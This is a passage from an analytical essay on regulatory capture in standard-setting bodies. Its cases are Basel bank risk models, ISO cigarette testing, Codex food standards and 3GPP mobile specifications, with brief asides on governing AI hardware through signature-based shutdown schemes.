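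Banks reported an average default probability of 1.76 percent for loans where the estimates affected capital, but 2.59 percent of those loans defaulted. The same banks were slightly too pessimistic about loans where the estimates did not affect capital, reporting 2.62 percent when 2.17 percent defaulted. The researchers also compared estimates for companies that borrowed from two of these banks, only one of which had moved its loan to the new system. For the same company in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29 percent lower.

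The gap was widest among the loans that seemed safest. In the quarter with the lowest estimates, banks reported an average default probability of 0.06 percent, but 0.53 percent of the loans defaulted. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of all these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76 percent. The safest-looking quarter accounts for €24.4 billion of that increase.

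The total is a rough estimate. The period also began with a severe recession, when honest forecasts based on past data would have been too low. But the recession can't explain why the same banks made no such error on their other loans, or why the gap persisted through the recovery. The 45 banks also increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to banks that stayed with the standard method, so a rule meant to match capital to risk helped the largest banks grow.

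### The smoking machine

Cigarette packs in many countries carried tar and nicotine figures that came from a machine. It took two-second, 35-milliliter puffs, and a laboratory measured what came through the filter. The ISO committee that set the method relied on CORESTA, the Cooperation Centre for Scientific Research Relative to Tobacco, which began in 1955 as a research organization for the industry's chemists. CORESTA did the science, ran the trials and recommended a method, which the committee usually turned into a standard with few changes. At the committee's 1995 meeting, only seven of the 52 people present said they represented their national standards body, and two more ran the secretariat.

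The readings misled smokers because people smoke differently from the test machine. Manufacturers made tiny holes in the filters, which let in air and diluted the smoke. Smokers partly cover these holes with their lips or fingers, which the machine did not do, and they can take bigger puffs if they are getting too little nicotine. A cigarette with a low machine reading could therefore deliver far more tar to a smoker. Companies sold such cigarettes as "light" or "mild", which suggested a health benefit that did not exist. The European Union used the same readings to set legal limits on tar.

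Some of the blame lies with the people who used the test for the wrong purpose. It could rank cigarettes under identical conditions, but the US Federal Trade Commission stated when it adopted its own version in 1967 that the test did not measure what any human smoker inhaled. The commission had specified that version in 1966, three years before CORESTA published its method. Accounts differ on who borrowed from whom, but a public agency chose much the same test, so CORESTA's hold on the ISO committee can't fully explain the design.

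The industry's influence is clearer in a later revision. Litigation in the United States forced tobacco companies to publish their internal documents, including a 1993 memo by Manuel Bourlas, an executive at Philip Morris. He described how the company had prepared for a European limit of 15 milligrams of tar per cigarette. Countries were using slightly different tests, and Philip Morris led a team from 23 markets that spent three years unifying them. The new ISO method gave readings about 1 milligram lower for cigarettes near the limit. Marlboro's reading fell from about 15.5 milligrams to about 14.5, and Bourlas pointed out that "no product change ever took place".

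There was good reason to have a common test, because small differences in procedure had made tar readings differ by about 10 percent between countries. Any common method would have changed somebody's results. But Bourlas presents the unified test as the company's strategy for dealing with the limit, not as a way to measure tar more accurately.

### Learning or capture

Regulators cannot avoid depending on the people they regulate. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, notes that financial firms have more information than their regulators, so regulators have to deal with them constantly. It says it is hard to judge objectively whether these relationships are essential or corrupting. An industry may also persuade a regulator because it is right, and outsiders often lack the data to dispute its claims.

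Errors that follow incentives are a reason for suspicion. The German banks with less capital reported lower default probabilities than other banks did for the same company in the same year. Relative to actual defaults, the estimates were also lowest where a small reduction in them saved the most capital. Interest rates are stronger evidence, because banks charged an average of 8.8 percent on the loans whose estimates affected capital and 7.9 percent on the others, which suggests that they knew which loans were riskier.

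A more innocent explanation is the winner's curse. A bank whose model is too optimistic about a company will offer it the best terms and win its business, so the bank's new loans will tend to be ones it has misjudged. This fits the finding that the problem was worse in loans made after the reform than in loans made just before it, but it does not explain the interest rates. Both explanations may be partly true. Neither requires fraud, and Behn and colleagues say they are not alleging it.

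Banks can mislead supervisors without capturing them. Behn and colleagues state that they have no evidence of capture and that their results fit a naive supervisor equally well. Officials had to check hundreds of models, one at a time, and could not see the interest rates. The largest of the 45 banks also understated default probabilities less than the others did, which fits poorly with the theory that supervisors are more lenient with larger banks. After the problem became known, regulators used Basel III to set minimum values for some estimates and add the output floor, and in 2017 the European Central Bank began a review with more than 200 on-site examinations. But the Basel Committee's *IRB approach*, the rulebook chapter that contains the formulas, was still in force in August 2026.

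The evidence of intent is much stronger for tobacco. In 1993 a Philip Morris employee advised a colleague to keep the technical work inside CORESTA and get ISO's endorsement afterwards. A company document from 1990 describes the advantage of such an endorsement: local authorities often accept a "precooked" solution from a credible international organization because they fear going against international trends. CORESTA's minutes from 1996 record a complaint that government laboratories "were eager to have their say" on the smoking methods. For a planned test of hand-rolled cigarettes, CORESTA proposed to settle the method before inviting outside laboratories to help validate it. If the aim had been to learn whether the method worked, CORESTA would have had little reason to keep competent outsiders away until it was finished.

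The tobacco case counts as capture even on the strict standard. Companies deliberately controlled the work, and the result served them for decades at the expense of health and safety, which are part of ISO's stated purpose. The main doubt is what an independent committee would have done, given the American agency's choice. The bank case shows dependence on industry and a costly failure of supervision, but the evidence that banks captured their supervisors is weak.

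### Independent measurement

Outside checks made a limited difference. The German banks' underestimates were smaller for companies with a credit rating from an outside agency, perhaps because a supervisor could compare the bank's estimate with the agency's rating, but only 0.1 percent of the companies had one. In 2013 the European Central Bank examined the loans of 25 German banks and made them set aside about €3 billion more for losses on business loans, or 0.5 percent of what they had lent to companies. Banks that used their own models for a larger share of their loans tended to need bigger corrections, but the correlation was only 0.33, which could be chance in such a small group.

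In Canada, the federal government and British Columbia modified the ISO test to include more intense smoking. Companies then had to report a range of yields instead of one flattering number. Even a range could not show what a particular smoker would inhale. In 2000, as governments prepared to negotiate a tobacco treaty, a meeting sponsored by the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended removing the machine readings from packs and banning words such as "light". The WHO also asked its own network of laboratories to develop test methods. Scientists from two Imperial Tobacco companies compared these methods with the industry's own in a presentation, *Comparison of WHO SOPs, CORESTA CRMs and ISO Standards* (2017).

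Competitors can also expose a bad measurement. In the 1980s British American Tobacco sold a cigarette called Barclay as having only 1 milligram of tar. Its filter had channels that smokers' lips inevitably blocked, which raised the reading to 5 milligrams. Philip Morris protested, and the two companies fought over the test at several ISO meetings. British American Tobacco replied that all ventilated cigarettes delivered more to people than to machines. This was true, and it embarrassed both companies. By 1989 they had settled, agreeing that CORESTA would develop a new method for filters like Barclay's, the readings for conventional cigarettes would stay the same, and Philip Morris would drop its litigation. The dispute exposed one misleading product, but the test still understated what smokers got from other ventilated cigarettes.

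Rivals might be an even weaker check under Buterin's scheme for AI hardware. The same weekly signatures would unlock every machine, so a company that revealed a competitor's model to be more dangerous than reported would risk shutting down its own data centers too. Only a company that stood to gain from a pause would have a commercial reason to speak up. The institutions that sign would therefore need their own measurements, but even outside evaluators currently depend on AI companies for access to their models.

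## Codex Alimentarius: food companies in the negotiating room

Food companies can influence decisions more directly at the Codex Alimentarius Commission (Codex) than tobacco companies could through CORESTA at ISO, because many food company employees attend as members of national delegations. Codex sets international food standards, such as how much of a drug may remain in beef or how much protein baby formula must contain. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the WHO created it in 1963, and its members are 188 countries and the European Union.

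Codex is supposed to protect consumers' health and ensure fair practices in the food trade. These aims can conflict, since a label warning parents about sugar may protect children but make an imported product harder to sell. This complicates accusations of capture, because a delegate who puts trade ahead of health can reply that trade is also in the mandate.

### From guidelines to trade law

Codex standards are voluntary, but they became much more important in 1995, when the World Trade Organization (WTO) began work under agreements that treat international standards as a benchmark for national food rules. As Thow, Jones and colleagues explain in *Increasing the public health voice in global decision-making on nutrition labelling* (2020), WTO law presumes that a rule which follows an international standard does not create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A government with a stricter rule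 may have to justify it scientifically. Complaints about stricter rules rarely become formal disputes, but the threat of a dispute can be enough to deter a country with few trade lawyers from going beyond standards that Codex describes as minimums.

Thow, Jones and colleagues interviewed 28 officials, academics and campaigners for *Global Governance of Front-of-Pack Nutrition Labelling* (2019). Four interviewees who worked in public health described companies telling governments that a health measure broke Codex rules when the legal position was unclear. Everyone the researchers approached in the food industry declined or did not reply, so the study does not include the industry's account.

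### Committees, hosts and delegations

A standard passes through eight steps, which Smythe (2013) outlines in *What's the Beef with Food standards?* A committee usually proposes the work, and after the full Commission approves it, a working group led by one member writes a draft. Governments comment on the draft, and the committee brackets the disputed passages and negotiates over them. At the eighth step the Commission decides whether to adopt the result. Codex prefers consensus, but unlike the Basel Committee it can vote, and a simple majority is enough.

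Each committee has a host country, which provides the chair and pays for the secretariat and the meetings. Countries with a large stake in a subject therefore have a reason to volunteer. Canada has long hosted the labelling committee, and the United States hosts the one on residues of veterinary drugs. At the veterinary drug committee's first session in 1986, the American chairman complained about countries that "needlessly impose a 'zero' tolerance" for residues. In 1998 its chair sent a limit for a dairy hormone on to the final step while admitting there was no consensus. A host can evidently speed up a proposal, although the Commission has still not adopted this limit.

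Every member has one vote, and each government decides who sits in its delegation. Company employees often attend as advisers, as they do at the International Maritime Organization, and a delegation may let an adviser vote in place of the country's representative. Other companies take part through trade associations with observer status. Observers can't vote, but they can circulate papers, talk to delegates and speak when the chair invites them. Poorer countries struggle to keep up. Many working groups operate only in English, and a typical committee meeting draws fewer than half as many national delegations as the full Commission.

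### Counting the seats

Two studies used attendance lists to count who came to Codex committee meetings. *The Politics of Regulating Foods for Infants and Young Children* (Boatwright, Lawrence and colleagues, 2021) covered the nutrition committee while it revised the standard for follow-up formula, a milk product for children between six months and three years old. *Understanding the Politics of Food Regulation and Public Health* (Boatwright, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) covered the labelling committee while it wrote guidelines on front-of-package nutrition labels.

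| Average share | Nutrition committee, 2015–2019 | Labelling committee, 2016–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Delegates from ministries other than health | 37.2% | 59.8% |
| Delegates from the food industry | 28.5% | 16.1% |
| Delegates from health ministries | 21.9% | 13.5% |
| Delegates from civil society | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Delegations from high-income countries | 44.7% | 47.9% |
| Delegations from low-income countries | 6.8% | 4.9% |
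| Observers from the food industry | 70.8% | 63.1% |

The figures for rich and poor countries are shares of delegations, though both papers describe them as shares of delegates. If rich countries also sent bigger delegations, their share of the people in the room was probably larger than these figures. The abstract of the 2024 paper puts the industry's share of observers at 84.2 percent, which contradicts its results section. Some delegates to the nutrition committee gave no employer, so the reported industry share there may be somewhat lower than the true share.

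Attendance lists show that industry was a steady presence at the nutrition committee's eleven sessions from 2009 to 2019. Of the 189 Codex members, 134 sent someone at least once, but only 37 attended nine or more sessions, and 30 of those 37 brought people from companies or trade associations. Business representatives made up an average of 73 percent of the French delegation and 68 percent of the German one. Of the 67 observer organizations, 40 were business associations. One of them, the International Special Dietary Foods Industries (ISDI), represented baby food makers, and Nestlé belonged to all 22 of its member associations. People from ISDI also sat in New Zealand's delegation in 2018 and 2019, which gave the association a voice among both members and observers.

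The Coca-Cola Company spread its employees even more widely. Thow and colleagues found nine at the labelling committee's meeting in May 2019, five of them in the delegations of Australia, Mexico, India, Argentina and Chile. Coca-Cola's seat in Chile's delegation evidently did not decide the country's position. Chile had introduced stop-sign warnings for food high in sugar, salt or fat, which much of the industry opposed, and Boatwright and colleagues count it among the countries that took the public-health side at Codex.

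### What the formula makers got

The revision of the formula standard gives a better idea of how much these seats helped companies, because their requests can be compared with what the committee had agreed by the end of 2019.

The companies did best on the marketing rules. Formula makers often give products for different ages nearly identical names and packages, so that an advertisement for one also promotes the others. Health advocates call this cross-promotion and wanted the standard to forbid it by name. The United States objected that Codex had no definition of the term, and ISDI, the European Union and others called the ban too prescriptive. After the labelling committee agreed that there was no clear definition, Australia proposed other wording. Eleven countries that had supported the ban, including Mali and Burkina Faso, then gave up the term "in the spirit of compromise". The committee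 also declined to look for a definition in WHO documents. But much of the restriction remained, because the agreed text prohibits images, words and numbers that cross-promote formula for older infants.

Companies got less of what they wanted on the formula's composition. The old standard required between 3.0 and 5.5 grams of protein per 100 kilocalories, which later research found to be too much. ISDI wanted a new minimum of 1.65 grams, while the dairy industry wanted to keep a high maximum. The committee chose a minimum of 1.8 and, for older infants, a maximum of 3.0. It also required a clinical evaluation of formulas with less than 1.8 grams, although ISDI had asked for the looser phrase "scientifically substantiated". For children over one, the committee prohibited added sucrose and fructose despite objections from the United States, Australia and New Zealand. It also capped carbohydrates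 at 12.5 grams per 100 kilocalories. Several countries had asked for 14, citing a report by experts whose work Nestlé, Danone, Abbott and other formula makers had helped to fund.

Some of these results suited both businesses and health advocates. Dairy exporters supported the higher protein minimum because they would sell more milk, while Kenya and Tanzania worried about low-protein formula in places where children already got too little protein. As in Young's account of Basel II, companies with different products wanted different rules.

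Boatwright and colleagues conclude that rich countries and industry groups dominate the process. That is fair as a description of the attendance but too strong as a description of the text, and the researchers themselves say that they do not establish causality. Their table of positions on labelling allows a rough test of whether members with company delegates took more industry-friendly positions. Of the 21 members with at least one industry delegate, 15 took the side the researchers classify as commercial, compared with eight of the 20 members with none. The difference is in the expected direction, but the group is small, and countries that export formula have their own reasons both to bring companies and to oppose restrictions. The European Union took the commercial side without any company delegates. Kenya criticized cross-promotion in a year when its delegation included industry, while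 Mali and Burkina Faso changed their positions when only government ministries represented them.

### Warning labels

The labelling guidelines are harder to score because the committee avoided the main question, which was whether the guidelines should cover warnings such as "high in sugar". Twelve countries wanted them to, and fourteen members, including the European Union, did not. Trade associations called such warnings alarmist and preferred labels that also mention a product's good qualities. The final guidelines neither endorse warnings nor rule them out. They allow symbols, graphics and text about a food's nutrients or overall nutritional value, and call for "scientifically valid consumer research".

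Thow and colleagues had argued that the main goal for public health should be to leave governments free to adopt strong labels. By that standard, a vague text is tolerable and better than some earlier proposals, one of which would have recommended a single label for each country or region. But a government with mandatory warnings can't point to a clear Codex endorsement if a trading partner complains.

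The guidelines also leave out infant formula and follow-up formula. ISDI had asked for special dietary products to be exempt. Two networks that campaign for breastfeeding had asked for the same thing for the opposite reason, because they feared that companies would use a favorable nutrition label as an advertisement. Anyone who knew only ISDI's request and the final text would probably have credited the exemption to ISDI's lobbying.

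### Close votes on growth promoters

Governments have fought hardest over drugs that make farm animals grow faster or leaner. Exporters that use them want Codex to set a maximum residue limit, the amount of the drug that may remain in the meat, because a country that bans meat within that limit has to defend the ban under WTO law.

In 1995 the Codex Alimentarius Commission voted on limits for five growth hormones, and its official report gives the counts. Spain, speaking for the European Union's members, moved to postpone the decision and lost by 31 votes to 28. The United States then asked for a secret ballot, and the Commission adopted the limits by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions. China had voted with the exporters against postponement, so its later alliance with the European Union had not yet formed. The European Community's observer complained that a secret ballot contradicted the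 Commission's promise of transparency and hinted that the Community might rethink its participation. This exit threat came after the vote, and several of the Community's own governments promptly dissociated themselves from it.

At the same session the European side won a vote, 33 to 31, to postpone a standard on bovine somatotropin, a synthetic hormone that makes cows produce more milk. Monsanto had developed the hormone, and the United States had asked for the standard. The motion passed because Hungary, Iran, Lebanon and South Korea, which had opposed the delay on growth hormones, supported this one. In 2015, after a third favorable assessment by the scientific panel, the Commission again failed to agree, as DairyReporter reported in *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard*. By then Monsanto and the United States, the most powerful member, had failed for two decades to get the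 standard they wanted.

The closest vote concerned ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner. Farmers give it to the animals until shortly before slaughter, so some remains in the meat. In 2012, after years of deadlock, Ghana asked for a vote. According to USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012), members agreed by 92 to 41 to vote in secret, this time at the European Union's request. They then decided by 68 to 64 to proceed and adopted the residue limits by 69 to 67, with seven abstentions.

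The American delegation to that session had 13 government advisers and eight from outside government. One member was Joel Newman, the president of the American Feed Industry Association. Petfood Industry reported in *AFIA applauds adoption of feed additive max residue limits* that he afterwards called the vote "much bigger than ractopamine". His presence shows that the industry had access, but the American government had pressed for the limit for years as a trade priority. Because the firms and the government wanted the same thing, we can't tell from the vote which of them was leading.

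Exporters won by a wider margin in 2023, when the Commission adopted limits for zilpaterol, a similar drug, by 88 votes to 49. *Codex adopts standards on E. coli, remote audits and growth promoter* (Food Safety News, 2023) reports that China called the result disappointing and that the European Union said it would not accept meat from treated animals. The European Union had tried to stop the standard in 2012, when it opposed even asking the scientific panel to assess zilpaterol, saying it would block adoption anyway. If it had succeeded, there would have been no draft and no vote to count, as Koetter warned about Basel.

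### Experts, equal votes and poorer members

Codex's main defense is that it relies on independent scientists. A joint FAO and WHO expert committee carried out the assessment behind the ractopamine decision. In *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*, the WHO called the assessment rigorous and said it found that the permitted residues have no impact on human health. The committee's members come from a roster of 39 scientists with five-year terms, and the two agencies, rather than companies, pay for them to attend.

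This is a strong answer to the charge that exporters forced an unsafe standard through, but doubts remain. In 2009 the European Food Safety Authority doubted there were enough data on ractopamine's effects in people. China objected that the panel had not properly tested the organ meats that Chinese consumers eat more often. The experts also answer only the question Codex puts to them. In 1995 the Commission adopted four principles, over European opposition, that give science the leading role and admit other factors only if they bear on consumers' health or fair trade. Concerns about animal welfare therefore carry little weight, which helps any exporter whose drug has passed the safety assessment. This is better described as influence than capture, because a majority adopted the principles openly and there are good reasons to keep a food-safety body to questions of safety.

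Funding may become a weakness for the expert panels. In 2012 the United States and the European Union warned that the panels were short of money and raised the possibility of accepting non-government funds. Any such funds would have to comply with FAO and WHO rules on independence. Smythe fears that corporate funding of the panels' assessments could undermine the whole system.

The second defense is formal equality. Ghana's request for a vote counted as much as an American one would have, and the United States sometimes loses. After the WTO agreements, for example, the Codex Alimentarius Commission adopted a broad set of guidelines by 46 votes to 16, over a US objection that it was highly inappropriate to do so before members had studied the legal consequences. But equal voting also favors blocs. The European Union cast 27 votes on ractopamine, one for each of its members at the time.

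Codex also has a trust fund that helps poorer members attend meetings. In its first twelve years, the fund sought $40 million but received $18 million, from 15 member states. Paying for travel does not give a country specialists to prepare its position beforehand, and rich countries and companies have far more such specialists.

The ractopamine vote achieved less than the exporters had hoped. The European Union, China and Russia refused to accept the standard, and Smythe notes that the European Union and China together accounted for about 70 percent of the world's pork consumption. China demanded outside verification that American pork was free of ractopamine, starting in March 2013. Brazil, which had approved ractopamine, banned its use to protect its exports, and the American pork producer Smithfield began raising many of its pigs without it. The losing side could reject the standard because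 Codex standards take effect only through national law and buyers' decisions. A country whose AI hardware stopped without a weekly signature could not disregard a decision in this way. Losing by two votes would harm it far more, so it would have a much stronger reason to try to influence the voters beforehand.

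## 3GPP: mobile standards written by equipment makers

Companies can attend Codex meetings only through a government's delegation or an observer's seat, but they can be members of 3GPP (the 3rd Generation Partnership Project), which writes the technical specifications for mobile networks. Its specifications let a phone from one maker work on a network built by another, in almost any country. 3GPP wrote the specifications for 4G and 5G and is now studying what should go into 6G.

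### How companies write a specification

Seven standards organizations run 3GPP, two in Japan and one each in Europe, the United States, China, South Korea and India. A company that joins one of them can become a member of 3GPP. Members send engineers to working groups, each responsible for one part of the system, such as the radio signal or security. The engineers submit papers proposing text and negotiate over them.

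Under the rules that 3GPP (2026) put into effect in January, the groups try to reach consensus. If they fail, the chair can call a vote, and a proposal passes with 71 percent of the votes cast. The groups rarely vote on technical questions. 3GPP's *Elections and Technical Votes* lists well over a hundred elections between March 2021 and May 2025, but only 11 ballots marked as technical and six on provisional agreements.

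Members face social pressure not to object. Meetings now begin with a reminder that they should sustain objections only "as a very last resort". *'Innovation doesn't come for free'* (Kinney, 2025) profiles Juan Montojo-Bennassar, who leads standards work at the American chip company Qualcomm. He says it takes courage to speak against a proposal in a packed room. In 33 days in June and July, his work took him to Prague, Helsinki, Sophia Antipolis, Beijing, Cambridge and Catania. A small company or a consumer group would struggle to keep up that much travel.

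The chair of a working group decides when the group has reached consensus, whether to hold a vote and how to word the question. If the group has to choose between two options, the chair splits the choice into two questions and picks which comes first. When enough members would accept either option, the order may decide the outcome. Chairs must be impartial, but they work for member companies and can't stand for election without a letter of support from their employer.

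Companies put up with all this partly because of patents. If a specification requires a patented technique, the patent becomes "essential", and every company that follows the standard needs a license. In 2024 licensing brought in 14 percent of Qualcomm's revenue but about 39 percent of its pre-tax earnings, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *ITU-R WP5D IMT 2030 Submission & Evaluation Guidelines vs 6G specs*.

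### Capture in a body that belongs to firms

Everyone expects a company to fight for its own technology at 3GPP. In *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization*, Baron and Kanevskaia say the violation occurs when the organization or its officials take one member's side. They cite court cases over chairs accused of favoring their employers, including a 2012 American case against Ericsson.

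3GPP's stated purpose is to produce specifications that work worldwide. One company, or one country's companies, could capture it by gaining lasting control of its chairs or votes and using that control to push through inferior technology. The members could also agree on something that suits them all but leaves the public worse off. Most of the debate about 3GPP concerns Huawei and China.

### Thirteen companies and their papers

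Thirteen companies supplied more than 78 percent of the papers for Releases 15 and 16, the first two sets of 5G specifications, and led 77 percent of the work and study items, although 3GPP had more than 600 members. Huawei was the most active, followed by Ericsson, Nokia, Qualcomm and China Mobile. These findings come from a study by the research firm Strategy Analytics, reported in *These are the Leading Companies* (Arnold, 2020).

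*Mapping the International 5G Standards Landscape* (2021), by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, cites a 2019 count of 19,473 papers submitted by Huawei and 15,072 by Ericsson. The groups approved 30 percent of Huawei's and 34 percent of Ericsson's, or roughly 5,800 and 5,100 papers. Totals vary because some counts include every edit to a proposed text, while others credit only the company that started it. SESEC, a European project that follows standards in China, also ranks Huawei first for 5G papers, both submitted and approved.

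These figures are now out of date, and there seems to be no equally detailed count for 6G, which is still at an early stage. ATIS (2026), 3GPP's American partner organization, expected the main studies to finish between March and June 2027, with binding specifications to follow. Partial evidence suggests that the leading companies are mostly the same. In January 2026, Gao (2026) ranked Ericsson second and Nokia third in technical contributions to 3GPP. GreyB, a patent research firm, finds telecom companies such as Huawei, Nokia, Ericsson and Qualcomm leading the 6G discussions, with newcomers from the aerospace, car and computing industries.

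Concentration alone is weak evidence of capture. Designing a radio interface takes years of expensive research, and the companies that have done it will naturally write most of the papers. The 13 companies also compete with one another, so we can infer little from their combined share about what any one of them could impose.

### Chinese companies and the Chinese state

American officials have told Congress that Huawei's growing number of leadership posts could lead to standards that hurt American companies. Baron and Kanevskaia tested part of this concern with attendance and leadership records from 3GPP and two bodies that develop Wi-Fi and internet standards. The Chinese share of attendees had risen, but Westerners were still a large majority. Chinese participants made up a much smaller share of working group chairs than of attendees. At 3GPP, working for a company from the European Union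 seemed to improve a person's chances of becoming chair.

Huawei was over-represented among chairs, as were other large companies such as Ericsson, Nokia and Qualcomm. Huawei also sent more people to each of the three bodies than any other company. Baron and Kanevskaia found that experience in standards work best predicts who becomes a chair, and Huawei had hired far more experienced people than its rivals. The two researchers expected Huawei's share of posts to grow but considered fears of a Chinese takeover premature.

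SESEC's figures look more alarming, with Chinese entities holding 36 percent of 3GPP's leadership posts in October 2021, up from 19 percent in 2017. They are compatible with Baron and Kanevskaia's findings because the two counts measure different things. SESEC counted posts by the organization that held them and included vice-chairs, whereas Baron and Kanevskaia counted Chinese individuals among the chairs and compared them with attendance. A Chinese chair employed by Qualcomm would count as Chinese only in Baron and Kanevskaia's figures, and a Swedish chair employed by Huawei only in SESEC's.

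Counting vice-chairs as well as chairs can reverse which country appears to lead. ITIF counted leaders by the home of their parent company in the groups that design services and overall architecture. Between 2011 and 2021, Chinese companies held more chair positions than American companies (11 to 5) but fewer vice-chair positions (26 to 50). The August 2025 election results in TelecomTV's *Running towards Rel-19 freeze* show the opposite pattern. Across six working groups, people from Chinese companies won one of four chairs and six of 11 vice-chairs. Another chair went to Motorola, whose nationality can depend on the counting method because its phone business belongs to the Chinese company Lenovo.

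SESEC's 36 percent is also spread over several companies. Huawei held six of the 20 Chinese posts, one fewer than Samsung held in total, and China Mobile held four. The figure would be worrying only if these companies acted together. Some of them answer to the government. Yicai Global's *China’s SASAC Holds Meeting to Speed 6G Future Industry Development* (2026) reports that the agency in charge of state-owned enterprises set priorities for their 6G work in August. This is evidence that the state directs those companies, but not that it controls 3GPP. In 2021, 24 percent of members were Chinese. If everyone voted, that would be far short of the 71 percent needed to pass a proposal and slightly short of the share needed to block one.

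3GPP has since made such control harder. A large company can join several times through its subsidiaries and get a vote for each membership, but in 2023 3GPP capped each corporate group at 16 votes, with no more than eight through any one regional organization. A company that uses all 16 still has 16 times the voting power of a small one. Companies must also now declare the region of their headquarters for elections, and normally no more than two of a working group's three leaders may come from companies with the same regional designation. Montojo thinks these changes make it much harder for one region to dominate, and his view is more persuasive because he works for a rival of Huawei.

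### The contest over 5G codes

The clearest story of Chinese companies backing one another comes from a 2016 dispute over error correction. Noise damages radio signals, so a transmitter adds extra bits that help the receiver repair mistakes. A channel code is the method for calculating those bits from the message. 4G used turbo codes for data, and 3GPP had to decide whether 5G should keep an improved version or adopt one of two alternatives.

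Low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, which Robert Gallager invented at MIT around 1960, add many checks to a message, each covering only a few bits. The receiver adjusts its guesses about the bits until every check passes. It can work on many checks at once, so the codes suit very high data rates.

Polar codes, which the Turkish engineer Erdal Arıkan published in 2009, make some bit positions more reliable at the expense of others. Suppose every transmitted bit has a 50 percent chance of getting lost. To send two bits, A and B, the transmitter sends a bit that shows whether they differ, then sends B. The receiver can recover A only if both transmissions arrive, so it loses A 75 percent of the time. Once it has A, it can recover B from either transmission, so it loses B only 25 percent of the time. Repeating the step with four bits gives loss rates of about 94, 56, 44 and 6 percent. After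 many rounds, nearly every position is either almost perfect or almost useless. The transmitter puts the message in the good positions and fills the rest with values already set in the receiver. Polar codes work very well for short messages, but the standard decoder handles bits largely in sequence, a drawback at very high speeds.

Qualcomm led the campaign for LDPC, with Samsung among its allies. Huawei, supported by many other Chinese companies, led the one for polar codes, and a smaller group preferred turbo codes. At a meeting in Lisbon in October 2016, the working group chose LDPC for long blocks of mobile broadband data. In Reno, Nevada, that November, it chose LDPC for the short blocks too and polar codes for the control channel, which carries brief instructions on when and how a phone should transmit.

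Lenovo first supported LDPC but later switched to Huawei's proposal. ITIF treats this as anecdotal evidence that Chinese companies may coordinate their votes, and quotes Lenovo's founder, Liu Chuanzhi, who wrote in 2018 that Chinese companies "should be united". At the time, Chinese internet users were accusing Lenovo of having let Huawei down. The remark is good evidence of patriotic pressure on the company, but it does not show that Beijing gave an order. Lenovo may also have had a technical reason to switch, since the meetings dealt with blocks of different lengths.

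Huawei did not win the data channel despite national solidarity. The result is easy to defend on technical grounds, because each code got the job that suited it and 4G phones had already used one code for data and another for control. The split was also politically convenient, because it put both camps' codes in every 5G phone. Nothing in the outcome shows that politics produced a worse standard, so the case does not meet Carpenter and Moss's second test for capture.

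### The Entity List

The most abrupt government intervention in 3GPP's work came on May 16, 2019, when the US Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List. American companies then needed a license to send them most goods and technology covered by US export controls. Explaining technology aloud can count as releasing it, so an engineer who described a proposal in a meeting with Huawei employees had to wonder whether this was legal.

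The US government repeatedly changed its rules on working with Huawei on standards, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorization of Certain “Items” to Entities on the Entity List* (2022) recounts. Within days of listing Huawei, the bureau issued a temporary license that allowed work with the company on 5G standards. In August 2019 it removed that permission, saying existing rules were sufficient, and published an advisory opinion that it later withdrew. In June 2020 it allowed companies to share certain technology for standards work with Huawei, but not with other listed companies. It extended the exemption to all listed companies only in September 2022, more than three years after it first listed Huawei.

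The standards bodies reacted cautiously at first. IEEE, the engineering association behind the Wi-Fi standards, barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals. It issued a statement on May 22, 2019, and replaced it on June 2 (IEEE 2019). 3GPP briefly required its chairs that year to open meetings with a statement about compliance with American export law. Baron and Kanevskaia report that both organizations reversed or revoked their statements after members objected. ATIS now tells 3GPP members that they are responsible for their own compliance.

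One country's export rules changed how 3GPP's chairs ran meetings, but this falls short of capture because the change did not last and Huawei remained the largest contributor to 5G standards in 2021. The rules also unintentionally hurt American companies. The bureau admitted that uncertainty had "caused U.S. companies to limit their participation", and it concluded that losing American influence over standards was a bigger danger than sharing some low-level technology.

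The exemption applies only when the participants intend to publish the resulting standard. An international body that assessed unreleased AI models or the design of advanced chips would handle secrets, so it could not count on a similar exemption. A country that controlled the necessary technology could use its export law to decide which foreign experts could see the evidence.

Governments have become more involved as work on 6G advances. NTIA's *Call to Action for 6G Leadership and Security* (2026) announces cooperation between the United States and friendly governments, though it also says they should avoid duplicating the work of industry-led bodies. Lan's *Competition in the age of 6G* (2026), published in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, describes the initiative as an attempt to shape standards through alliances and reduce China's influence. Each side accuses the other of bringing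 state power into a technical process, and both accusations have some merit. Chinese proposals have caused more alarm in the UN's telecommunications agency, where governments are the members, than in 3GPP.

### Protection by rivals

3GPP's members are competitors, so they have good reason to check one another's proposals. Ericsson's engineers can tell when a Huawei proposal is bad, and Ericsson loses money if the group adopts it. A company that wants special treatment has to get past experts who understand exactly what it is asking for, whereas regulators often don't understand a bank's risk model that well.

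Rivals are much less useful as a check on each other when they want the same thing. According to ITIF, Qualcomm could collect as much as $16.25 in patent royalties on each phone and Ericsson $5.00, while Huawei planned to charge $2.50. A phone maker that paid all three in full would owe $23.75 per phone, and its customers would probably bear some of that. Companies with large patent portfolios therefore have little reason to prefer free techniques. Members may also find it easiest to reach consensus by including everyone's favorite option, which makes equipment more complicated. In 2025 Apple, Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia, Samsung and others endorsed a principle, reproduced in Qualcomm's *3GPP Release 20*, that 6G should avoid multiple options for the same function.

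No one at 3GPP has the job of speaking for phone users. Industry groups can join as "market representation partners" and give advice, but they have no vote on specifications. This has done less harm than one might expect, probably because when a standard doesn't work, the companies that wrote it soon lose money. Phones fail to connect, and network operators, many of them members too, refuse to buy the equipment. Companies that voted on whether AI hardware could keep running would not face the same financial pressure, because most of the harm from a dangerous model could fall on people who were never their customers.

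## The International Telecommunication Union: states competing for posts and proposals

Many of the Chinese companies active in 3GPP also send proposals to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), where member governments hold the votes. European states founded the organization in 1865 to link their telegraph networks, and it became a UN agency in 1947. It coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits, helps poorer countries get connected, and publishes technical standards called recommendations. Recent accusations of capture mostly concern the standards and mostly involve China.

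### From a company's paper to a national rule

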